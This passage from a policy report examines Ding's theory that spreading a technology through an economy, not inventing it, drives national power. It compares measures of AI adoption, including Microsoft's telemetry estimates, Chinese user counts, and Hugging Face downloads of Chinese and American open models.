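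These studies support part of Ding's argument by showing that the use of technology explains much of why some countries are rich, and that access to a technology is not enough. Comin (2016), in *The Evolution of Technology Diffusion and the Great Divergence*, also recommends that poor countries invest in the knowledge they need to adapt imported technology, which is similar to Ding's advice. But most of the variation in these studies is between rich and poor countries, while Ding's cases are rivalries between advanced economies, where adoption delays were much shorter and differences in use much smaller. Differences in technology use may therefore not explain why America outgrew Germany, even if they help explain why Britain became richer than India.

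The studies also measure income per person, which is only part of national power. Switzerland is rich but not a great power, as Ding accepts. Similarly, heavy use of AI could make the United Arab Emirates richer without making it as powerful as a much larger country.

### What the theory implies about foreign users

Ding's theory and the economists' studies are both about domestic adoption. Britain gained from the machines used in British workshops. When a Belgian workshop installed a British machine, the Belgian owner got the productivity gain. Britain earned money from the sale but faced a stronger competitor.

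If a South Korean firm builds a useful product on a Chinese open-weight model, the theory predicts a gain for South Korea but none for China. Ding cites an estimate that 93 percent of productivity growth in rich countries came from knowledge that originated abroad. If that is roughly right, countries benefit greatly from foreign inventions, and a country that releases its models openly may be helping its rivals grow.

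Downloads are also a weak measure of use. A download shows that a technology has arrived, and Comin and Mestieri found that arrival explained less and less of the income gap over time.

Foreign users may still be valuable to the supplier, either because they come to depend on it, as critics of Huawei's telecom networks feared, or because they adopt its standards. But Britain rose by mechanising at home, so its rise is not evidence for either effect.

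### Objections to the theory

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable in the journal *Asia Policy*, sets out the main objections to Ding's book, and Ding replied in the same issue. The reviewers mostly admired the book, and it persuaded Drezner that scholars had paid too much attention to leading sectors.

Three revolutions are a small sample, and only two of them clearly distinguish between the theories. Ding also chose the key technology in each case after the outcome was known: iron machinery for Britain, machine tools for America, and computers for the contest with Japan. Drezner objects that the theory is of little use today unless someone can identify a general-purpose technology in advance. If green energy turns out to matter more than AI, countries may need quite different institutions to spread it. Ding answers that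 researchers have some methods for identifying these technologies early, such as counting how many fields of technology have patents that mention an invention. In a similar study of job advertisements, machine learning looked more like a general-purpose technology than 3D printing, nanotechnology or blockchain did.

The argument about institutions has a similar problem. Wei and Solingen, political scientists at the University of California, Irvine, want to know in advance which kinds of training system work, rather than infer them from which countries won. For example, Germany had excellent universities and technical schools and still lost to the United States in productivity, so Ding has to say that it had the wrong kind of education. He concedes that the book does not specify the right kind. He says that the form changes from one revolution to the next while the function, broadening engineering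 knowledge, stays the same. That is reasonable as history, but it doesn't help much with forecasting.

Ding's book has some statistical evidence beyond its case studies. One chapter compares software training and the spread of computers across many countries, which tests whether skills lead to adoption but not whether adoption leads to power. A study by the economist Michelle Alexopoulos comes closer to testing the second link. As Ding describes it, measures of how widely information about new products and processes was spreading tracked later changes in productivity better than research spending and patents did. That supports diffusion as a predictor of growth, though growth is only one source of influence.

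The Japanese case may have a simpler explanation. David Kang, a professor of international relations at the University of Southern California, argues that Japan was never likely to match the American economy because it had too few people. Japan had about half of America's population, not about a third as Kang says, but it would still have needed twice the American income per person to draw level.

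Ding replies that Japan's challenge was real. In the early 1990s, its income per person peaked at around 85 percent of the American level, and its total output reached 71 percent. These figures must use different prices, because Japan had half as many people, so 85 percent of American income per person would have put its total output at about 43 percent of America's. The 71 percent was probably calculated at market exchange rates, when the yen was very strong. Kang is therefore right that Japan's size made overtaking unlikely, whatever happened with computers. Ding's explanation is still useful for the narrower question of why Japan's productivity stopped catching up.

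Kang applies the same arithmetic to China. With four times as many people as the United States, China needs only a quarter of the American income per person to have an economy of equal size. Ding objects that power depends on efficiency as well as size, because a large, poor population uses up much of what it produces. The political scientist Michael Beckley measures power by multiplying total output by output per person. On that measure, China would have a quarter of America's power if their economies were the same size. China could therefore become the stronger power while using AI much less intensively than the United States does if Kang is right, but not if Beckley's measure is better.

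Drezner's other main objection is that few politicians plan as far ahead as the theory requires. If a general-purpose technology takes a generation to change an economy, the causes of a shift in power are in place decades before anyone sees it. The same delay limits what the theory can predict about AI. A generation from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is the late 2040s, so the theory could be entirely correct and still give no guidance about who will have influence in 2030. Ding replies that leaders can at least use it to see what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers. On the wider complaint, Ding says that scholars should find out how technology affects the rise of great powers and leave policymakers to act on the answer.

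Drezner also finds the theory "devoid of politics". Spreading a technology creates losers, who may resist it. Wei and Solingen give the example of American efforts to block renewable energy. They add that a country's ability to use a technology can depend on foreign suppliers, a point the book mostly leaves out. China, for example, has had trouble obtaining advanced chips, and a country that lacks hardware may be unable to run AI for everyone who wants it, even if it has all the engineers it needs.

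Ding told the senators in 2023 that military power is outside the theory's main scope. He said that measures of innovation may deserve priority for questions about military strength, control of supply chains or prestige. But he noted that a military can be first to field an advanced system and then take a long time to get it to most of its units.

Finally, AI may not spread the way electricity did. Wei and Solingen ask whether it is a special case because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread, and Ding's reply does not address this. The question matters for the theory because every industry needed engineers to redesign its factories around the electric motor, whereas an AI model can do some of the comparable work itself. It can write some of the software that connects it to a firm's records, and it can teach the staff to use it. If models do more of this work, a shortage of engineers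 will hold a country back less, and the long delay could shrink.

Better models would then spread faster because they need less adapting, and the frontier would matter more to adoption than it did with machine tools. If AI could also speed up its own development, an early lead would be even more valuable. But more capable models would not remove obstacles that have little to do with engineering. Ding reports that China's large state-owned companies hesitated to move their data to the cloud because they worried about security, and that internet censorship cut small firms off from foreign cloud services.

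## Which countries use AI most, and how is use counted?

Microsoft publishes the broadest comparison of domestic adoption. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each of 147 economies who used generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images or other content on request. The edition for the second quarter of 2026 came out on 21 September, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026).

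| Share of people aged 15–64 who use generative AI | First half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 15.1% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 26.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |

The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) and البيان's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026) put generative AI use in the United Arab Emirates at 73.3 percent. 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) gives 70.1 percent, probably the first-quarter figure carried over by mistake.

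Nam (2026), in *[Graphic News] S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption*, reports that South Korea gained the most percentage points in the quarter and now ranks 12th. Use in the United States rose by 1.7 points, compared with one point worldwide, although the country's rank stayed at 21st and MediaPost's headline describes it as stalling.

A ranking by share also doesn't reflect population size. The third of working-age Americans who use AI number more than 70 million, while the United Arab Emirates, which leads the ranking, has only about nine million people of working age. The United States therefore has roughly ten times as many users.

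The gap between metropolitan and rural counties explains little of the low American rank, although Microsoft attributes part of the rank to uneven use within the country. In its *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven*, average use is 32.9 percent in metropolitan counties and 16.2 percent in rural ones. Use is also higher in counties with many residents aged 18 to 24, which often have a university. If every county had matched the metropolitan average, the national figure for the first quarter would have risen by less than two points, to about 33 percent, compared with 47.8 percent in France.

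The gap in AI use between richer countries (Microsoft's "Global North") and poorer ones widened from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 a year later. The ratio of use in the richer group to use in the poorer group hardly changed, rising from 1.75 to 1.78. Gaps in percentage points usually widen when two groups are both on the early part of an S-shaped adoption curve, so the wider gap is weak evidence that poorer countries are falling further behind.

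### How Microsoft gets from Windows computers to a national figure

*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft measures AI use from telemetry, the usage records that Windows computers send it unless the user opts out. Microsoft counts the people who used their computer for at least 90 minutes in a month and calculates what share of them visited AI services such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. The records come from more than a billion devices, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026).

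In some countries, particularly in parts of Europe, most users opt out. When a country's opt-in rate is below the world average, Microsoft blends the country's figure with the global one:

adjusted share = w × country's share + (1 − w) × global share

Here w is the country's opt-in rate divided by the world average, so a country with half the average opt-in rate has a w of 0.5.

Microsoft then adjusts for people without a computer. It estimates the number of computers per working-age person and rescales the result, so that the country with the fewest gets a factor of 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1. Finally, it adds people who use AI on phones, assuming that the ratio of phone to computer use is the same for AI as for the web in general, and subtracts an estimate of the people who use AI on both.

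The imaginary country of Avaria can serve as an example. It has 10 million people of working age, and all the figures are invented.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Active Windows users who visit AI services | Observed | 40% |
| Blend with a global share of 20%, with w at 0.5 | 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 20% | 30% |
| Computers per person: 3 million run Windows, which has 75% of the market | 3 million ÷ 0.75 ÷ 10 million | 0.40 |
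| Rescale, where the lowest country has 0.05 and the 90th percentile is 0.75 | (0.40 − 0.05) ÷ (0.75 − 0.05) × 0.9 + 0.1 | 0.55 |
| People who use AI on a computer | 30% × 0.55 | 16.5% |
| People who use AI on a phone, if phones and computers carry equal web traffic | 16.5% × 1 | 16.5% |
| Total, less those who use both | 16.5% + 16.5% − (16.5% × 16.5%) | 30.3% |

Only the first row shows AI use that Microsoft observed, and the assumptions in the later rows greatly affect the result. If Avarians who opt out use AI as much as those who don't, the blending is a mistake and the figure should be 39 percent. The last row assumes that someone who uses AI on a computer is no more likely than anyone else to use it on a phone. Misra and colleagues accept that the true overlap is probably larger, which would make their totals slightly too high. At the extreme, if everyone who uses AI on a phone also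 used it on a computer, Avaria's figure would fall to 16.5 percent.

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) also lists internet access among the corrections. Misra and colleagues separately use internet access to calculate the share of people online who use AI. If 10 percent of a country's people use AI but only 25 percent are online, 40 percent of those online use AI. On this measure, some poor countries look much less reluctant to adopt AI than their overall rank suggests, and their main problem is internet access.

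Ethiopia, Uganda, Tanzania and five of their neighbours had too little data for separate estimates, so Misra and colleagues gave them one figure for the whole of East Africa.

Microsoft's measure counts the people who use AI but not how much each of them uses it. A student who asks a chatbot for one recipe counts the same as a programmer who works with one all day, and a bank whose software sends a model a million requests overnight adds no users. For the older technologies that Comin and Mestieri studied, intensity of use came to matter more than early arrival. If the same is true of AI, Microsoft's ranking omits the more important factor, intensity of use.

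### Why the Chinese figure is weak

Microsoft estimated that 15.4 percent of people aged 15 to 64 in China used AI, compared with 26.3 percent in the United States, Campus Technology reports. China has about 970 million people in that age group, so this would mean about 150 million users. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body that surveys internet use, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, more than three times as many.

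Microsoft's figure for China is probably far too low. Misra and colleagues say they have limited telemetry for China, Russia and Iran, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) repeats the warning. The 19 services that Microsoft covers, listed in *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), include DeepSeek, Baidu's ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, but not Doubao, a chatbot from TikTok's owner ByteDance that is among the most popular in China. Many people in China also use AI only on their phones, and Microsoft does not observe phone use directly.

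The official count also has weaknesses. It comes from a government that promotes AI and would like to report high adoption. It includes children and pensioners, and people who use AI only occasionally may answer yes when surveyed.

American surveys also give much higher figures than Microsoft does. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) found that 54.6 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2025, about twice Microsoft's estimate. If all of China's 515 million users were of working age, they would make up 53 percent of that age group, and the true share must be somewhat lower. The surveys therefore put the two countries fairly close together in mid-2025, with the United States perhaps slightly ahead. The surveys used different questions, so this order could easily be wrong, but Microsoft's 11-point gap is not good evidence that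 China is far behind in everyday use.

### What the AI companies' own data add

Anthropic and OpenAI can measure use of their own products directly instead of estimating it from Windows computers. Anthropic's usage index divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the working-age population in the countries where Claude is available. A country with 2 percent of that population and 6 percent of the use scores 3. In Anthropic's September 2025 report, Israel scored 7, the United States about 3.6 and India about 0.3.

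This index is closer to a measure of intensity, because heavy users add more to it than light users. The United States does better on it than on Microsoft's ranking, which suggests that Americans who use AI may use it a lot. But Claude is an American product especially popular with programmers, so the score may be high partly because the United States has many programmers and Anthropic is well known there.

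OpenAI ranks countries by messages per person on the consumer version of ChatGPT. It publishes only the ranks, so the tenth-ranked country might have twice the use of the twentieth or almost the same. The ranking excludes companies' use of OpenAI's models through business accounts and their own software.

Neither company offers its chatbot in mainland China or Russia, so those countries are missing from the data even though people there use AI. To a lesser extent, the data also undercount AI use in countries with popular local products. If a French office switches from ChatGPT to Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, France falls in OpenAI's ranking although its domestic adoption has not changed. Outside the United States, the two companies' figures measure uptake of American AI. Microsoft's figure also counts Chinese, Russian, French and South Korean services, so it is a better guide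 to domestic adoption wherever its telemetry is good.

### Wealth and office work

Murugan and colleagues tried to explain the differences between countries by the jobs people do. They started from estimates of each occupation's exposure, meaning the share of working time that AI could save. Researchers at the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, produced these estimates. They asked 1,640 workers in Poland to judge how far machines could take over a sample of 2,861 tasks, had experts review the answers, and trained a model to extend the judgements to nearly 30,000 tasks.

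A country's exposure is the average over its workers:

national exposure = sum over occupations of (share of workers in the occupation × exposure of the occupation)

Office and knowledge work accounts for 61 percent of jobs in the United States and 14 percent in India. In a simplified example, if all such work had an exposure of 0.40 and all other work 0.18, the United States would score 0.31 and India 0.21. The study uses 40 occupational groups in 141 countries, and its scores range from 0.14 in Burundi, where most people farm, to 0.37 in Luxembourg, where many work in finance.

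Murugan and colleagues then compared exposure with Microsoft's figures for the first quarter of 2026. Countries with 0.10 more exposure tend to have an AI usage rate about 20.3 percentage points higher among working-age people (the paper's introduction says 19). In the simplified example, this puts predicted American use about 21 points above Indian use. The same increase in exposure is associated with twelve times as much use of Claude per person. Exposure alone accounts for 61 percent of the variation between countries in Microsoft's measure, 77 percent in Anthropic's and 81 percent in OpenAI's.

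Murugan and colleagues found that exposure added almost nothing to their prediction of national adoption once they included a country's share of white-collar workers and its income per person. The share of white-collar workers accounts for 91 percent of the variation in exposure, and income per person accounts for 77 percent. The detailed judgements about tasks therefore predict adoption no better than these two statistics, which weakens the earlier evidence that jobs drive adoption.

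Those two statistics are hard to separate because rich countries have more office jobs. Money could raise AI use directly, by paying for computers, fast connections and subscriptions. It could also raise use indirectly, through office jobs, since an accountant has more use for a chatbot than a farmer does. A comparison of countries at a single date can't show how much each effect contributes.

Microsoft multiplies AI use among Windows users by a factor for computers per person, so a rich country would score higher than a poor one even if their Windows users behaved identically. This adjustment must account for some of the 0.83 rank correlation that Misra and colleagues found between AI use and income per person. It can't account for the whole correlation, because the Anthropic and OpenAI data don't depend on counts of computers, and exposure predicts AI use even better in those data.

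Within countries, exposure can be a poor guide to use. Women's work is more exposed than men's in 126 of the 138 countries with data, mainly because more women work in offices and sales. Yet Murugan and colleagues cite studies in which women were less likely than men to adopt AI at work, so a lack of tasks that AI could do doesn't explain the gap.

A country's mix of jobs also changes too slowly to explain recent growth in use. Use in South Korea rose from 25.9 percent to 40.6 percent in about a year, while its wealth and mix of jobs can hardly have changed. New products are a more likely cause. Misra and colleagues observed sharp rises in use after the Chinese company DeepSeek launched its free assistant in January 2025, and Microsoft says better handling of Japanese helped adoption in Japan. Progress in models therefore seems to raise use, as those who emphasise the frontier would expect,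 but it can do so outside the country that made the model, since people elsewhere could also use DeepSeek's.

If rich countries adopt AI because they are rich, adoption is a problematic predictor of national influence. A high adoption rate would partly reflect existing economic strength, and it would correlate with influence even if AI had contributed nothing. Countries whose AI use is unusual for their income are more informative. Misra and colleagues find that use in the Emirates and Singapore is far above what their income would predict, while use in the United States and Denmark is below it. China would be the most interesting case, but the study of job exposure has no estimate for it because the International Labour Organization lacks sufficiently detailed Chinese job data.

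### From people to firms

The historical theory of diffusion is about firms that reorganise their work, and the number of people who use chatbots is a poor measure of that. Surveys often fail to distinguish between having tried AI, using it often and having changed how work is done.

Misra and colleagues cite a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 78 percent of organisations used AI in at least one business function in 2024, up from 55 percent a year earlier. The US Census Bureau, which surveys American businesses every two weeks, found that less than 10 percent were using AI in the middle of 2025. Both figures can be right because the surveys count different things. McKinsey counts a company if one department uses AI for anything. The Census Bureau surveys businesses of every size, most of which have only a few employees, and it asked whether they had used AI in the past two weeks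 to produce goods or services. When it widened the question late in 2025 to cover any business function, the share rose from about 10 percent to about 17 percent.

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20 percent of EU businesses used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent in 2024. This figure can't be compared directly with the American one to show which firms are ahead, because Eurostat leaves out businesses with fewer than ten employees, which tend to use AI less, while the American survey includes them. Even within Eurostat's sample, 55 percent of large firms used AI, compared with 17 percent of small ones. Comparisons between EU countries are more reliable because every country asks the same questions. Denmark was at 42 percent and Romania at 5 percent.

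The Danish result also shows how much a country's rank can depend on whether one counts people or firms. Denmark came only 19th in Misra and colleagues' ranking of people, at 26.6 percent, which they noted was low for its income. But Denmark is one of the European countries where Microsoft may have little telemetry, and there the blending pulls high figures down towards the global average. The business survey gives reason to suspect that Microsoft's estimate for Denmark was too low.

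China's count of 515 million users covers individuals, so it doesn't measure how many Chinese firms use AI or what they use it for. That is a serious gap, because Ding's argument that China spreads technology badly is mostly about firms.

None of these business surveys measures how often people use AI. Bick, Blandin and Deming surveyed American workers and found that they spent only 5.7 percent of all working hours using generative AI in August 2025, when more than half of adults were users. A country can therefore have wide adoption while using AI for only a small part of its work. Use could grow a great deal without any new users, and Microsoft's measure would not count that growth.

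Evidence that AI has changed the work itself is rarer and comes mainly from single workplaces. Murugan and colleagues cite a study of a large call centre, where generative AI helped staff solve 15 percent more customer problems per hour, with larger gains for less experienced workers. That company had built the AI into the job. More often, employees start using chatbots on their own and the firm doesn't change how it works. In Taiwan, for example, Microsoft found that workers were adopting AI faster than their companies were planning for it (Jing, 2026, *Taiwan outpaces world in AI adoption, but firms lack strategy, Microsoft finds*).

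### Robots in factories

Industrial robots are easier to compare across countries because they are physical objects that suppliers sell and install. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted 542,000 new industrial robots worldwide in 2024. China installed 295,000 of them, or 54 percent, and the United States installed about 34,000. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so it installed roughly twice as many robots per person. China also had more than two million robots at work, the most of any country.

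Robot installations are better evidence of diffusion than a count of chatbot users, since a manufacturer that installs a robot usually has to rearrange a production line around it. China's lead in installations also counts against the idea that it is bad at spreading technology in general. But robot installations are weak evidence about AI. Most industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer has programmed, and China's lead partly reflects how much of the world's manufacturing takes place there. An economy made up mostly of offices, hospitals and shops could use AI heavily and buy few robots.

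## Whose open models do developers download and build on?

Most of the evidence on which countries' open-weight models are used abroad comes from Hugging Face, which records how often developers download each model and how many new models they build from it. Chinese models lead on both measures, but published figures for China's share of downloads range from 17 to 56 percent, mainly because analysts count different things.

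### How Hugging Face counts downloads and derivatives

A model on Hugging Face is a folder of files, and a large model's weights may fill dozens of them. To avoid counting one download many times, the platform counts requests for one file, usually a small settings file called config.json. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, every request for that file counts as a download, even one that asks only for information about it. A program that already has the model can therefore add to the count by checking whether its copy is up to date.

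Download counts can overstate or understate how much a model is used. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of how widely developers use open language models, warns about both problems. Suppose a software company in Belmark has a test system that downloads a Corland model every time a programmer changes the code, 40 times a day. Over 250 working days, that adds 10,000 downloads. A bank that downloads the same model once, copies it to its own servers and uses it to answer a million customers adds only one download.

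*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter count, drawn from Hugging Face's internal records, with at most one download per user per model per day. Under that rule, the company's test system would add 250 downloads a year. The ordinary figures Hugging Face gives publishers have no such limit, according to its *Hub documentation*.

Developers who publish an adapted model, or derivative, can tag it with the base model they started from, and analysts count the derivatives tagged with each base. This count misses any derivative whose developer doesn't fill in the tag. Lambert and Brand count a derivative only if it has more than five downloads and its base is on their list of about 1,500 language models. They also leave out copies that someone has only converted to another file format, for example to run on a laptop.

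Some models are built from other models. DeepSeek, for example, made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B by training Meta's Llama on the output of its own R1 model. Classifying models by publisher shows whose finished models people choose, and counts this one as Chinese. For some of their results, Longpre and colleagues instead follow the tags back to the original model, which makes this one American and shows whose models developers started from.

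### European, American and then Chinese leadership

Lambert and Brand describe three periods since the release of ChatGPT. European models led first, entirely because of two models from the French company Mistral, and made up 58 percent of new derivatives in January 2024. American models took over after Meta released Llama 3 that April, with a permissive licence and a range of sizes. By August, developers were building 44 percent of new derivatives on Meta's models. Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 a month later, and developers began switching to it. Total downloads of Chinese models passed the American total in late July 2025, and Qwen passed Llama in September.

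Europe comes first only because Lambert and Brand start their count at ChatGPT's release. In the longer record that Longpre and colleagues use, American models had more than 60 percent of downloads before late 2022. Most of those models classified text or images rather than generating them.

| Downloads of language models, by maker's region | Total by March 2025 | Total by March 2026 | Added during the year | Share of downloads added |
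|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1,150 million | 1,053 million | 62% |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 546 million | 32% |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 98 million | 6% |

The totals include downloads from the years when Europe and America led, so the downloads added during the year better reflect what developers choose now.

The date when China overtook the United States is less certain than it looks, because Lambert and Brand changed their data source shortly before it. Until July 2025, they used historical records with suspicious spikes removed. They then switched to their own daily counts, which they did not filter in the same way, and China took the lead within weeks. This change is less likely to explain the later lead of more than 400 million downloads, because derivatives show the same shift. Chinese models were the base for 10 percent of new derivatives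 in November 2023 and 70 percent in February 2026. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development during 2025* reports that Stanford University researchers found 63 percent in September 2025. Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, also moved towards Chinese models.

Most of China's lead comes from Qwen, one company's model family, which had 942 million of the 1,150 million Chinese downloads. All other Chinese models together had less than a third of the American total. In February 2026, developers built 69 percent of new derivatives on Qwen and only about 1 percent on all other Chinese models combined. American downloads are almost as concentrated, with Llama accounting for 476 million of 723 million. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* reports that Llama is still by far the most downloaded Western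 family even though Meta no longer updates it.

A country's position in open models can therefore change when one company changes its plans. Meta's share of new derivatives fell from 44 percent to 11 percent in a year and a half. Alibaba has already kept some strong models closed, including Qwen 3.6 Plus. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) find in *Beyond DeepSeek* that government support has contributed substantially to the success of China's open-weight models, and warn that this support may not continue.

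There was no sign of a decline by the summer of 2026. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August report, which counts 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, compared with 82,506 for Google's models and 2.6 times as many as for all of Meta's. Developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year, so there must have been about 110,000 when the year began. That fits the count of more than 113,000 in Hugging Face's spring report (Hugging Face, 2026). Chinese models still led in another Hugging Face survey that autumn, according to 凤凰网.

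Larger numbers for Qwen come from looser definitions. Hugging Face's spring count rises above 200,000 if it includes every model with Qwen in its tags. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, and CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, presents this as an overall total, separate from the 151,448 on Hugging Face. Even the 151,448 may include many simple conversions. Hugging Face found 28,531 copies of Qwen models in GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. If all of these are in the count, they make up nearly a fifth of it.

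### Did the best models win the most users?

People who emphasise the frontier expect users to follow the best models, and the timing gives them some support. The best Chinese open model passed the best American one on LMArena in December 2024, and Chinese open models passed American ones in total downloads about seven months later. Lambert and Brand suggest that a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in use, because people choose the best model by default.

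But the model that passed the Americans was DeepSeek V3, which has more than 250 billion parameters and is far too big for most developers' own machines. The downloads went mainly to small Qwen models. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or fewer had 32.9 million downloads, slightly more than the 32.8 million for all models from Zhipu, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. Zhipu and Moonshot, whose models come closest to the American frontier on benchmarks, had only a small share of the downloads.

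The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) summarises an August report in which Hugging Face attributes Qwen's popularity with developers to regular releases, a wide range of sizes and a permissive licence. Quality probably mattered too, since a small Qwen model may have been the best of its size. A country could make the best small model without being near the frontier in overall capability.

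### Why China's share is 17 percent in one count and 56 percent in another

Longpre and colleagues found that Chinese models had 17.1 percent of downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, and American models 15.8 percent. Hugging Face's spring report put the Chinese share at 41 percent. According to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, that figure covers February 2025 to February 2026, when the American share was 36.5 percent. For popular new models, The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* gives a Chinese share of 44.2 percent and an American share of 27.9 percent. Lambert and Brand's totals imply a Chinese share of 56 percent and an American share of 35 percent.

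| Count | Which downloads | Period | China | United States | China's share of the two countries' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | All kinds of model under a year old, one download per user per model per day | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% | 52% |
| Hugging Face, spring report | Models on the platform, probably leaving out most makers without a country | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% | 53% |
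| The Decoder | Popular new models, repeat requests included | 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% | 61% |
| Lambert and Brand, all years | About 1,500 language models from the US, China and Europe | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% | 61% |
| Lambert and Brand, last year only | The same | March 2025 to March 2026 | 62% | 32% | 66% |

China's share is only 17.1 percent mainly because the denominator includes downloads that belong to no country, which make up more than half of the total. Of the downloads that Longpre and colleagues counted, 33.8 percent were of models published by individuals with no listed organisation, and another 23.8 percent were of models from international or online groups. Without these, China's share rises to 40 percent and America's to 37 percent, almost exactly the figures in Hugging Face's spring report. The same report attributes about half of all downloads to makers without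 a clear home country. China and the United States could hardly have 77.5 percent between them if these makers were in the denominator, so Hugging Face probably left most of them out.

It isn't obvious that an analyst should leave them out. Some are hobbyists who train image models in a particular artistic style, and others repackage large labs' models. One of the repackagers, lmstudio-community, converts models to run on personal computers. It had 16.4 percent of downloads, more than all American organisations together. Downloads of a Qwen model it has converted count for lmstudio-community, not Alibaba. The Chinese share of 17.1 percent and the American share of 15.8 percent therefore both understate the use of models that originated in those countries.

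Lambert and Brand's figure is higher still because they count only models that write text and leave out those from before ChatGPT. This excludes many popular American and European models, including older models, image generators and embedding models, which turn sentences or pictures into lists of numbers so that software can search them by meaning. The time period doesn't explain the gap, since Lambert and Brand report a share of 62 percent for the year to March 2026, while Hugging Face reports 41 percent for nearly the same twelve months.

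Repeat requests also affect the figures. The Decoder's figures come from the same research project as the 17.1 percent, but apparently from its public dashboard, which uses the ordinary counts. China's 44.2 percent share is 2.7 billion downloads, which implies a total of about 6.1 billion. The stricter records that Longpre and colleagues used contain only 2.2 billion downloads for all models over five years, so much of the public total must be the same users downloading the same models again. The share of individuals without an organisation is also lower on the dashboard, at 13.9 percent, probably because automated systems download companies' models more often than hobbyists' models. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025), using the same dashboard for 2025, found a Chinese share of over 45 percent.

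Most of the disagreement disappears if we compare only China and the United States. China's share of their combined downloads is between 52 and 66 percent in all five rows, so it ranges from being barely ahead to having nearly twice as many downloads as the United States. The finding that China leads is well supported, but readers learn very little about the size of the lead from a newspaper that reports "41 percent" or "56 percent" without the denominator.

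Download counts for the same model family can differ widely between studies. Praas and colleagues count more than 500 million downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in 2025 alone. Lambert and Brand count only 476 million for all Llama models up to March 2026, probably because they removed spikes from the older data. Lambert and Brand also report over 3 billion downloads for the models they track, but their regional totals add up to 2.04 billion.

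Alibaba claims a larger figure than any of these, more than 3 billion downloads in six months. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) compares this claim with Hugging Face's 2026 figures of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Alibaba's figure averages more than 500 million a month, over three times Lambert and Brand's February count for Qwen. By 23 May, the 27 Qwen models in Lambert and Brand's lists of the most downloaded models had about 1.3 billion downloads since their release.

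Alibaba is therefore probably counting much more than Qwen language models on Hugging Face. Its count may include other kinds of model, copies made by other people, or downloads from ModelScope, its own platform. The comparison with Google and Meta would be fair only if their figures covered the same things. Judging by the other counts, Alibaba may well be ahead of both, but a ratio of seven or thirteen to one is not good evidence of how far.

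### Automated requests and very small models

Software makes many of the requests that Hugging Face counts. vLLM, a popular program for running models, automatically fetches an old Meta model called OPT-125M whenever its developers test new code. Hardly anyone uses OPT-125M for anything else. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, now fetch models from the platform too.

Models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83 percent of all-time downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1 percent, according to the AI Wire. One small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026, more than half of what Alibaba claims for its whole range of models in six months. Small models are cheap to run and easy to build into other programs, which then download them repeatedly. Some of these downloads reflect real use, such as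 a shop's search box that depends on all-MiniLM, but this isn't the kind of AI that governments have in mind when they talk about a race.

Downloads are also extremely concentrated. About 44,000 of the 2.96 million public models, or 1.5 percent, account for 99.2 percent of downloads. Concentration at the top is probably less extreme than Hugging Face's spring report suggests. The report attributes 49.6 percent of all downloads to the 200 most popular models. The figure of 200 looks like a misreading, because in the data of Longpre and colleagues that share belongs to 2,875 models, each of which was in the top 200 in at least one week.

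Downloads are so concentrated that a single model can change a country's share, and old models can hide recent changes. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models date from 2022, and none from 2026. Longpre and colleagues deal with this by counting a download only if the model is less than a year old. When they removed the limit, old American models made up a much larger share of the total, and when they shortened it to six months, the recent shifts became sharper. The one-year limit is sensible for measuring current choices, but it favours countries whose labs release new models often. It also excludes firms that have built a product on a two-year-old model and are happy with it.

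These distortions favour different countries. Old automated requests mostly help American models, while the popularity of small language models helps Qwen. Downloads also understate the use of very large models, because few people can run them at home and customers often use them through a hosting company that downloaded them once. This lowers the counts for DeepSeek and Moonshot, as well as for any American lab that publishes a large model. Longpre and colleagues warn against treating national download shares as direct measures of geopolitical strength.

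### Comparing models of the same size

Lambert and Brand designed the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM) to stop small models from dominating the comparison. It compares a model with others in its size class at the same age:

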